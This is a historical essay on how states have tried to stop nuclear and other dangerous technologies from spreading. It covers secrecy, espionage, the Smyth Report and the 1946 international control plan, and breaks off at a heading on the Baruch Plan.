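# Secrecy, Relinquishment and Policing: How States Have Tried to Stop Dangerous Technology from Spreading

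## What secrecy is meant to do, and the argument that it cannot last

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to actors that did not have it. People use the word mostly for nuclear weapons, but governments have faced the same problem with biological weapons, strong cryptography and now artificial intelligence. Whoever gets such a technology first usually wants to stop others from getting it, and keeping how it works secret looks like the easiest way to do so. Rossin (2001) writes in *Secrecy and misguided policy* that after 1945 secrecy was the obvious tool for scientists and statesmen who hoped to develop nuclear energy without spreading nuclear weapons, but that it could not stop basic scientific information from spreading. Many of the physicists who had worked on the bomb had predicted this. Their reasoning has shaped policy ever since, although some parts of it are better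 supported than others.

### Four ways to hold a technology back

Information control means any measure that keeps knowledge from others, including classification, limits on publication, self-censorship by scientists, and security against theft. Material control means limiting access to the physical inputs that a technology needs. An embargo on uranium, for example, can hold back even a rival that has obtained all the secret research.

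Relinquishment is an actor's decision to give up a technology it has, or not to build one it could. States rarely give up nuclear weapons they already have. The political scientist Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, counts South Africa as the only state that truly possessed nuclear weapons and then disarmed. Stopping early is more common. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany all explored the bomb and went no further, apparently in large part because they lacked a clear reason to continue. Policing means checking and enforcing restraint through inspection, supplier controls, sanctions or force. For example, an inspector may visit a plant and compare the drums there with those recorded in its ledger.

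Secrecy and embargoes are meant to limit what a rival can do. Relinquishment concerns what the rival chooses to do, and policing concerns whether it keeps to that choice. The same act can fit different categories depending on its purpose. A refusal to sell uranium is material control if it is meant to slow the buyer, and policing if it is meant to hold the buyer to a promise.

### What a nuclear bomb needs

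A nuclear bomb needs a design and fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Fissile material sustains a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Natural uranium is unsuitable because almost all of it is uranium-238, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the slightly lighter form that a uranium bomb requires. Enrichment, the industrial process that raises the share of uranium-235, is hard because the two forms are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by their tiny difference in mass. Plutonium forms after uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can then separate it out. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), separating uranium took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, while all the scientific work,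 theoretical and practical, took 8 per cent.

A stolen document can therefore save a rival some of the thinking, but the rival still has to build the plant. That is a reason to control material as well as ideas, and the United States and Britain did so early. By the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord judges that such control could not have lasted, because low-grade ore is too abundant. The *Franck Report* (1945), a memorandum to the Secretary of War from a group of scientists on the project, had already reached the same conclusion. It pointed out that the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, and that the chance that it had no large uranium deposits was too small to rely on for security.

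### How knowledge reaches others

Knowledge spreads from one actor to another by five routes, the most ordinary of which is publication. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and he published almost at once, although the Nazi government worried him. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard then begged colleagues to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April 1939, and its April article reported a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for one. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject. But Ord finds that important wartime papers on reactor materials and the new element neptunium appeared in prominent journals without the countries that needed them noticing.

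Governments fear espionage most, and Soviet spies did copy documents from the American bomb programme. But independent rediscovery, in which someone reaches a secret result by their own work, needs no leak. Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it to himself, even transferring his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

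Showing that a technology can be built also gives away information, even if nobody explains how to build it. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the whole world that an atomic bomb was possible.

The remaining route is the movement of people and goods. A country can learn something from a machine it buys abroad, and much more from a trained engineer. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never hire foreign weapon scientists. They send their own people to foreign laboratories, often under the heading of peaceful energy research, and bring them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them went on to run his country's Atomic Energy Board. After the Cold War, the United States paid Russian weapon scientists to stay in Russia but gave little attention to the foreigners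 who went there to learn.

People matter so much on this account because they hold tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement learned by practice or from other people that documents do not fully convey. Explicit knowledge, such as a blueprint or a table of measurements, can be written down and copied. Carrigan, who takes the distinction from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, gives the example of Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineers had the parts and the instructions, but many machines flew to pieces because workers had assembled them with bare hands. Traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Cloth gloves solved the problem. The example shows that a lack of tacit knowledge can delay a programme, but also that engineers can rediscover what they were never taught. Nobody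 had told the Iranians about gloves, and they worked out the solution themselves after losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

### The argument

The case against relying on secrecy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nature is open to all competent investigators, so what one team has found another can find.
2. Success reveals feasibility: once somebody has done the thing, everybody knows that it can be done.
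3. Secrets that many people hold will leak.
4. So secrecy delays capable actors but does not stop them.

The physicist L. N. Ridenour made the point about nature to a Senate committee in February 1946. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter from a guide to American classification, reprints his testimony. If he thought of a number and kept it to himself, he said, his listeners could not find it out. But if he withheld the critical mass of uranium-235, he would only be telling them that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help". The chapter calls a secret like the number he thought of a subjective secret. The date of an invasion is another, since it is short, arbitrary and easy to change if the enemy learns it. The number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases is an objective secret, a fact that no government chose or can change.

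This argument depends on the word "competent". During the war Britain and Germany both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a material for reactors. The Americans had the right answer, which Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish, and they eventually told the British. The Germans never found their mistake. Bomb-makers also know things that are not facts of nature. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told a House committee in October 1945 that its secrets came in three classes. One was scientific facts that had never been secret. Another was hundreds of solved technical problems, which other nations could also solve given money, labour and time. The largest was the skill of American workers and managers, which Groves did not think anyone would acquire "in a hurry".

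The mathematician Wiener gave the best-known statement of the premise about feasibility in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way" to it, and that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that the bomb could be built. Ord gives a reason based on incentives. Before 1945 no government knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost, and one that spent too little would lose everything it had spent, as in an auction where every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. Proof that the bomb worked removed much of that risk. The *Franck Report* had reasoned the same way before Hiroshima, and suggested that rivals left to guess would enter the race later and more reluctantly.

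Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, however, and nobody has measured it. A government that knows a route exists still has to find it, and needs the plant and experienced workers to follow it. The premise also applies only to successes that outsiders can see. A better method of finding submarines, for example, may work for years without any public display.

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. *Security Classification of Information*, the guide that includes Ridenour's testimony, treats the chance that a secret reaches an adversary as proportional to the number of people who know it, how often they communicate, how many copies they make and how many outsiders receive those copies. The guide suggests that the risk from careless talk may grow with the square of the number of people, since people talk in pairs. On these assumptions, a project that grows from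 100 people to 1,000 has ten times the risk of harbouring a spy and about a hundred times as many possible conversations.

But a large project need not share its secrets with its whole staff. The Manhattan Project told people only what their jobs required. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) reports the historian Alex Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of its employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon, though that is still more than a thousand of the roughly 125,000 people employed at the peak. Some secrets have also lasted. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, said in 1948 that the claim that no secret lasts "flies in the face of the facts". His example was a technique for detecting submarines by pulses, which the United States had spent years developing and kept from its enemies until it needed it.

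A Defense Science Board (1970) task force concluded in a report for the Pentagon that secrecy could not be relied on for long. Its members included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb and no supporter of disarmament. Drawing on experience rather than measurements, they guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. They thought that any "reasonably sophisticated group" could rediscover many technical secrets once it decided to try, and that a lead would not last unless each advance led to another.

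The word "capable" is the weak point in the conclusion. If a capable actor is one that eventually succeeds, then secrecy fails to stop capable actors by definition, and no failed programme could count against the claim. Many programmes have failed or made limited progress. Montgomery cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and finds that they helped the recipients less than one would expect. Missing tacit knowledge, weak industry and bad management all held them back. A fair test of the conclusion has to specify beforehand which actors count as capable.

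The set of capable actors can also grow. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that wider access to information and better tools for design and manufacture should eventually allow even developing countries to build the bomb, and sees evidence that this has already happened. If so, institutions built to control technology will no longer be enough, and Kemp wants policy to focus again on why states want the weapon.

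### What a delay is worth

Suppose a rival working alone needs six years to build some weapon. After one year, a leaked document cuts the remaining work from five years to three. The rival finishes after four years instead of six, so preventing the leak would have delayed the weapon by two years.

In March 1946, Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department made an estimate of this kind when it had to judge what the world would learn if American negotiators explained how international control of atomic energy might work. In its letter accompanying *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), the committee said these explanations might save as much as a year for a nation able to arm itself within five years. It doubted that any nation besides Britain and Canada could move so fast, and thought a slower programme would gain nothing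 appreciable.

The example of the invented rival shows why such numbers vary. A leak in the sixth year, with a few months of work left, can save the rival only those months. If its enrichment plant will take six years whatever its designers know, a leaked design saves no time. Secrecy is most useful when the rival is held up by missing knowledge. The Defense Science Board thought this happened late in development, when the missing knowledge is in detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and it wanted basic research left open. It thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent and guard the rest better.

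Secrecy also slows the side that practises it. If it holds the rival back by two years and the home programme by one, the lead grows by only one year. Wiener recalled that secrecy kept three American military projects apart during the war, so each had to solve the same equation afresh. This delayed the work by six months to a year, and probably more. Ridenour preferred what he called security by achievement, which meant leaving science open and staying ahead by working faster. In the Board's view, the American lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

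A lead gained through secrecy can cover the rest of a war or give engineers time to build a defence. The *Franck Report* even considered scattering American industry and city populations so that a small number of bombs could not cripple the country. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union did test a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Above all, the report wanted to use that time to reach an international agreement. Resident agents at the mines might ration each country's uranium ore or, if governments trusted one another more, inspectors might allow unlimited production and account for every pound. The report argued that an agreement needed such controls because no nation could stake its existence on trust in other nations' signatures.

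## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Physicists began keeping atomic research secret before any government asked them to. In 1935 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction two years earlier, proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on letters, cables and interviews, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected him of taking out patents to make money. The discovery of fission in December 1938 made a chain reaction much more plausible, and Szilard tried again.

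### The physicists' pact

In January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi had just arrived from Italy to join Columbia University. When Szilard pleaded for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!", because he doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might send a cable asking him not to publish. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later on other business and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the Paris team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

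The Columbia group had just found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy, and Fermi, who disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, asked the journal to delay publication. Once the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard disagreed, since nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can grow.

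On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

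Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which it expected long before any bomb. The team also doubted that every laboratory would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Its April article estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the article prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to approach their governments.

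Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment in early 1939, so if both had kept their results secret, they might have delayed other groups by some months. They could not have hidden the idea of a bomb, which *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to fission in 1939, describes as "common knowledge".

In 1940 self-censorship finally took hold in America. Szilard held back a long paper on reactors and persuaded a Columbia student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make the fissionable element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and proposed that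 they send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Authors would eventually get credit for the original date. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, without any government involvement. German troops were overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

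### Did secrecy mislead Germany about graphite?

The best-known success claimed for this censorship was withholding a measurement of how graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon and found that it absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but George Pegram, the physicist overseeing the group, sided with Szilard. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and concluded that graphite would not work, which left Germany dependent on heavy water. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed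 the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reanalyses the measurements in the German reports. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured here in millibarns. A German theorist had calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if carbon's cross section was at most 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 7.5, give or take 1, and the modern value is about 3.2.

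Most of the difference came from boron. A colleague had tested graphite of this kind and found no boron, so Bothe assumed his sample had none. It actually contained about seven boron atoms per million. Boron absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon does, so this trace more than doubled the sample's absorption.

If Fermi had published his figure of 3.0 millibarns in 1940, Bothe might have suspected his own sample, because Fermi's figure matched the one Werner Heisenberg had predicted from theory in 1939. Contrary to the usual account, the Germans did find the boron. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, but Bothe apparently never received Hanle's results directly. The German army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and this secrecy may be part of the reason the error went uncorrected.

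When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but still rejected graphite, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany was also short of the coke used to make graphite, and needed what it had for steel. The Americans were lucky that a Pennsylvania refinery produced unusually clean petroleum coke. In May 1942, a test pile of graphite made from this coke came within half a per cent of sustaining a chain reaction. The War Production Board then took over much of the graphite industry's capacity in order to make even purer graphite, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago ran that December.

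On this evidence, secrecy kept a useful hint from Germany for less than a year. Secrecy was not why Germany lacked clean coke, and Park and colleagues conclude that graphite reactors were infeasible there in 1942 whatever Bothe had measured.

According to Ord, one of the papers that went unnoticed was a correct Soviet measurement of graphite, published in the *Physical Review* in 1940. If he is right, an American journal had already printed the fact that Szilard fought to suppress. But Ord cites no paper for this, and Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon.

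The two accounts can perhaps be reconciled, since Ord also explains why a good figure for graphite would not have helped the Soviets much. Soviet scientists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and calculated correctly that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. Natural uranium works if the fuel sits in lumps spaced through the graphite in a lattice, an arrangement Szilard had worked out in July 1939. The Germans mostly tried layers and did not test a lattice until February 1945. Both countries might have learned more from Szilard's withheld paper, which had detailed calculations for a reactor of uranium and carbon, than from Fermi's figure.

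German physicists reached Turner's prediction about plutonium in July 1940, about two months after he did, and the British reached it early in 1941. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Withholding Turner's paper therefore gained almost no time against Germany but may have gained nearly three years against the Soviet Union. Even if the paper had been published, Soviet physicists might have missed it, since they overlooked the neptunium article for three years after the *Physical Review* printed it.

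### What the silence gave away

The Soviet Union had the scientists to act on such hints. *Time* magazine reported in *Russian Manhattan Project* that a team from RAND, an American research institute, had read the Soviet papers of 1939 and 1940 and judged Soviet nuclear physics as advanced as any country's. Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak were the first to show that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In February 1941, long before any spy reported on the British or American work, the Kharkov physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise military use of atomic energy. His letter drew on recent research, most of it published abroad.

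In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to a biographical note by Scientific Russia. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin. His own discovery may have made the articles' absence easier to notice. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific head, later recalled that the complete lack of an American response to the discovery had helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, according to a post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

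Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, when the names of leading physicists and chemists began to vanish from the journals. Whichever date is right, the silence was probably not decisive. Spies had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits those reports with changing the Kremlin's view that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Flerov's letter supported what intelligence officers already believed. The Breit committee might have avoided giving the clue by letting physicists keep publishing harmless papers under their own names, though this would have taken time from people it needed elsewhere.

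### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The American army took over bomb development in 1942, put its main laboratory at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, and enforced secrecy much more strictly than the physicists had. But about half a million people worked on the project at some point, and even under its need-to-know rule, the bomb's designers had to know how the parts fitted together. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that uses decrypted Soviet cables and notes from KGB files, finds other weaknesses: several agencies shared the work of catching spies, the project needed scientists too badly to be selective, and its leaders cared more about avoiding scrutiny from Congress than about espionage.

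The most valuable spies were physicists who believed in the Soviet cause. Klaus Fuchs had fled Germany because the Gestapo wanted him for his Communist Party activism. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and went to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. He argued that the Soviet Union should know about the weapon so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to such beliefs worked better than money.

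Ord gives a chronology of the main items that reached Moscow:

| Date | Information | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Summary of the British MAUD report | John Cairncross |
| Early 1942 | Britain, the United States and Germany are all working on a bomb | Several spies |
| March 1943 | A reactor can run on natural uranium, and makes plutonium for a bomb | Klaus Fuchs, uncertain |
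| February 1945 | Britain and the United States are buying up the world's uranium | Donald Maclean, uncertain |
| March 1945 | Implosion could be a useful technique | Unknown |
| September 1945 | Details of the explosive charges and the initiator | David Greenglass, a machinist |
| October 1945 | Very detailed description of the implosion bomb | Klaus Fuchs |

The MAUD committee was the British group that first judged a uranium bomb practicable. Cairncross was private secretary to a minister with access to secret files, and his summary of the committee's report reached Moscow at about the time American scientists saw the report itself. The report was encouraging partly because it greatly underestimated the cost. It put the price of a plant able to make ten bombs a year at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

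Implosion was the hardest part of the design. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early if two pieces are brought together only as fast as a gun can fire them. The Los Alamos scientists therefore surrounded a ball of plutonium with shaped explosive charges that squeezed it from all sides at once. The Soviet Union received this design twice, from separate spies. The second copy mattered because Soviet officials feared that the first might be American disinformation. Ord's dates for the two deliveries are not entirely consistent, since in one place he credits Hall with a detailed description in October 1944.

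Ord also lists "Perseus", an unidentified physicist who supposedly passed on summaries of 237 secret papers in the spring of 1943. He probably did not exist. Veterans of Soviet intelligence made the name public in the 1990s, but historians working from notes on KGB files, including John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, later came to regard him as an invention or a blend of real agents. The summaries could still be genuine, because other spies could have supplied them.

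By the end of the war the Soviet files held about 10,000 pages, enough to describe machinery in detail as well as basic ideas. The spies also sent plant designs from Oak Ridge, where the Americans enriched uranium, and a tiny sample of uranium-235. Even with the full American details, Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials, because Soviet solder, washers and epoxies differed from American ones. Rindzevičiūtė quotes the historian Michael Gordin on this point in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of a history of American nuclear secrecy.

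### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Soviet leaders had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and they learned from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 that the attempt had succeeded. This proof mattered more to the officials who controlled the budget than to the physicists, who had long thought a bomb possible. The Soviet project, which had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, expanded sharply after Hiroshima. The stolen papers also became more valuable, since they now described a method that worked. Stalin decided to copy the American route as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable.

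Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government itself published a description of much of that route. General Groves had commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write an official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report. Groves expected thousands of scientists to go home and talk. A published account would make clear what they could discuss, and they would face prosecution for revealing more. Officials also thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb, and that the Soviets could easily find out most of what the report contained anyway.

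The report covered uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production. It even disclosed that by June 1940 the Columbia group had considered "a heterogeneous mixture of graphite and uranium" probably the easiest way to a chain reaction. Szilard had worked to conceal this approach. The report left out implosion and some other technical details, which Groves thought were the secrets that mattered. His critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline, and Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, judges them "more right than wrong". Soviet managers could use the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers joining the project. A Russian edition appeared in 1946.

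One of the omissions failed. As a reactor runs, it produces substances that absorb neutrons and can shut it down, an effect called poisoning. The first edition of the report mentioned this in one sentence by mistake, and the editors removed that sentence from the second. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the editions sentence by sentence within a few months, and that the missing sentence alerted them to the importance of poisoning.

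### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American implosion design. Ord reports a common estimate that espionage brought the test forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, on whose work Ord draws heavily, favours two years, mainly because the Soviets heard about plutonium from spies in March 1943. Without spies, they would have learned of it from the Smyth Report in August 1945, 29 months later.

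Those 29 months are better read as an upper limit on the time this one piece of information could have saved, because for much of that period the Soviet project was small and had little uranium. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the Soviets had about two. A heavy-water reactor could run on that amount, but they had hardly any heavy water. Soviet troops then found uranium in defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, said it brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by all the espionage.

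The shortage was partly deliberate, as the United States and Britain controlled high-grade ore and left the Soviets with poorer supplies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that, with this ore, enriching enough uranium-235 for a simple gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive than making plutonium. But a plutonium bomb needs implosion, and spies supplied the design. On this view, espionage weakened an embargo that might otherwise have delayed the Soviets longer. The essay also argues that they would probably have built a bomb within a few years without any spies.

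Teller put the figure much higher. In a short article for the Hoover Institution, he wrote that Fuchs and others speeded up Soviet research "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years". He argued that Soviet scientists could not take risks unless they knew what was likely to succeed, because failure was severely punished. The argument has some merit, since the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, and a proven design protected them. But Teller gives no calculation for either number. Twenty years is hard to believe for a country that had first-rate physicists, a published account of the American project and proof that the bomb worked. Three years is possible if Soviet designers would have taken a long time to master implosion alone. Implosion had required some of the best experts in America, so an estimate based only on when the Soviets heard about plutonium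 may be too low.

### The next three countries

The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, after lags of seven, fifteen and nineteen years. These lags do not match how much each country knew in 1945. British scientists had written the MAUD report and worked at Los Alamos, but a secrecy law passed in 1946 cut off Britain's access to American work, and it tested its bomb three years after the Soviet Union. France had led the world in research on chain reactions in the spring of 1939. The Soviet Union started with worse access than Britain but put far more of its industry into the task. The American project had shown how much that mattered, spending more than a hundred times as much in the three years after the government fully committed itself as in the three years before.

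## The 1946 control plan, the secrecy law and Atoms for Peace

The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American military planners, but it came close to the date some government advisers had given. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant, who helped him run wartime research, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of early attempts to control the bomb, they wanted to share the science and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. That same month President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Hyde Park, New York, and chose complete secrecy. Their agreement, which Churchill later enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, rejected the idea of telling the world about the project to negotiate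 its control.

### Warnings in 1945

In June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned in the *Franck Report* that secrecy would fail however strictly the army enforced it. They pointed out that in peacetime the people who had worked on the bomb would scatter to colleges and research institutes, and many would keep working on closely related problems. British scientists already knew the basic results, and French physicists would soon catch up. The group thought it "foolish to hope" that secrecy could protect the United States for more than a few years.

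The group's advice on using the bomb depended on whether an international agreement was possible. If it was, the United States should demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on a city would make other governments less likely to trust a later American offer to give up such weapons. If no agreement was possible, the government should keep the bomb secret for as long as it could, while American plants spent five or six years building up a large stockpile. The group admitted that prolonged secrecy might backfire, since leaks could start the arms race anyway and the concealment would make other nations more suspicious.

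In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) made a political argument for approaching Moscow directly about the bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union would learn to make one in four to twenty years, and thought the date mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. If American diplomats negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he argued, Soviet leaders would become more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He wanted to offer to stop making bombs, and to lock up the existing ones, if the Soviet Union and Britain accepted matching limits. He conceded that this might bring the Soviet bomb a little closer. Stimson often gets credit for a different argument, that nobody can monopolise a scientific secret. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), for example, quotes the Los Alamos historian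 Nic Lewis, who says Stimson thought nuclear knowledge was a matter of nature and impossible to hide.

In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, attributed the forecast of four to twenty years to the scientists, industrialists and officers who had built the American bomb. He added that Stimson had not proposed telling anyone how to make the weapon. The forecast was too wide to settle the matter, because officials who believed in four years had reason to negotiate at once and those who believed in twenty could wait.

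When the Cabinet discussed Stimson's plan on 21 September, it talked mostly about whether to give away secrets. OSTI's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, reports that in polls that month about 70 per cent of the public and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing them. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the atomic monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. At a conference in London that autumn, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the talks made little progress.

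In November, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly accepted that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. They proposed that a United Nations commission work out how to control them, and the General Assembly set one up in January 1946.

### Why inspection alone looked too weak

The American delegate to this commission would need a plan, so Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its main scientist. Their report of March 1946 (Barnard et al.) is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

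The consultants first tried to design a treaty under which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check compliance. They unanimously rejected this approach because fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs require mostly the same mines and plants. If nations could run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the product.

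They would also need a great many inspectors. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably even students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able people would spend their careers looking for signs of bad faith, and expected the job to attract the sort of man who had once joined Prohibition squads. Less able inspectors would fall behind the technology, and could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

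The consultants worried most that such a treaty would give nations reasons to break it. A government that saw its neighbour legally producing plutonium might fear a secret bomb programme and start one of its own.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The consultants therefore proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, carry out the dangerous activities itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material) and run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would be allowed to research atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and operate small reactors and some power stations under licence.

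Under the consultants' plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so a country that opened its own mine would violate the plan by doing so. The consultants called this a "red light", because other governments could respond without proving what the ore was for. Under an ordinary inspection treaty, the mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to follow the ore for years to find out whether any of it went into weapons. The plan's rule would also apply to enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Inspectors would mainly look for prohibited facilities, which is easier than judging how a country uses permitted ones.

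The Authority would have no army to defend its plants, so a country could seize those on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations so that others would have similar facilities if this happened. A seizure would be a clear warning, and no country would start far ahead in the race that followed. The United States would give up its advantage in stages. It would share some theoretical knowledge during negotiations, industrial methods once the Authority was ready to use them, and bomb design last. Once the plan was fully in operation, there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

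Two technical assumptions in the plan were weak. National power stations were to burn "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with other isotopes to make it useless in bombs. The consultants thought that a country that diverted this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The press and public soon questioned this, and the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced in April that General Groves had gathered leading project scientists to examine how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that denaturing was not technically possible. Diluting enriched uranium with uranium-238 works until somebody enriches it again, but any mixture of plutonium isotopes that a power reactor would normally produce can be used in a bomb.

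The plan also assumed that one body could own every uranium mine. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, ore had proved too plentiful for that.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

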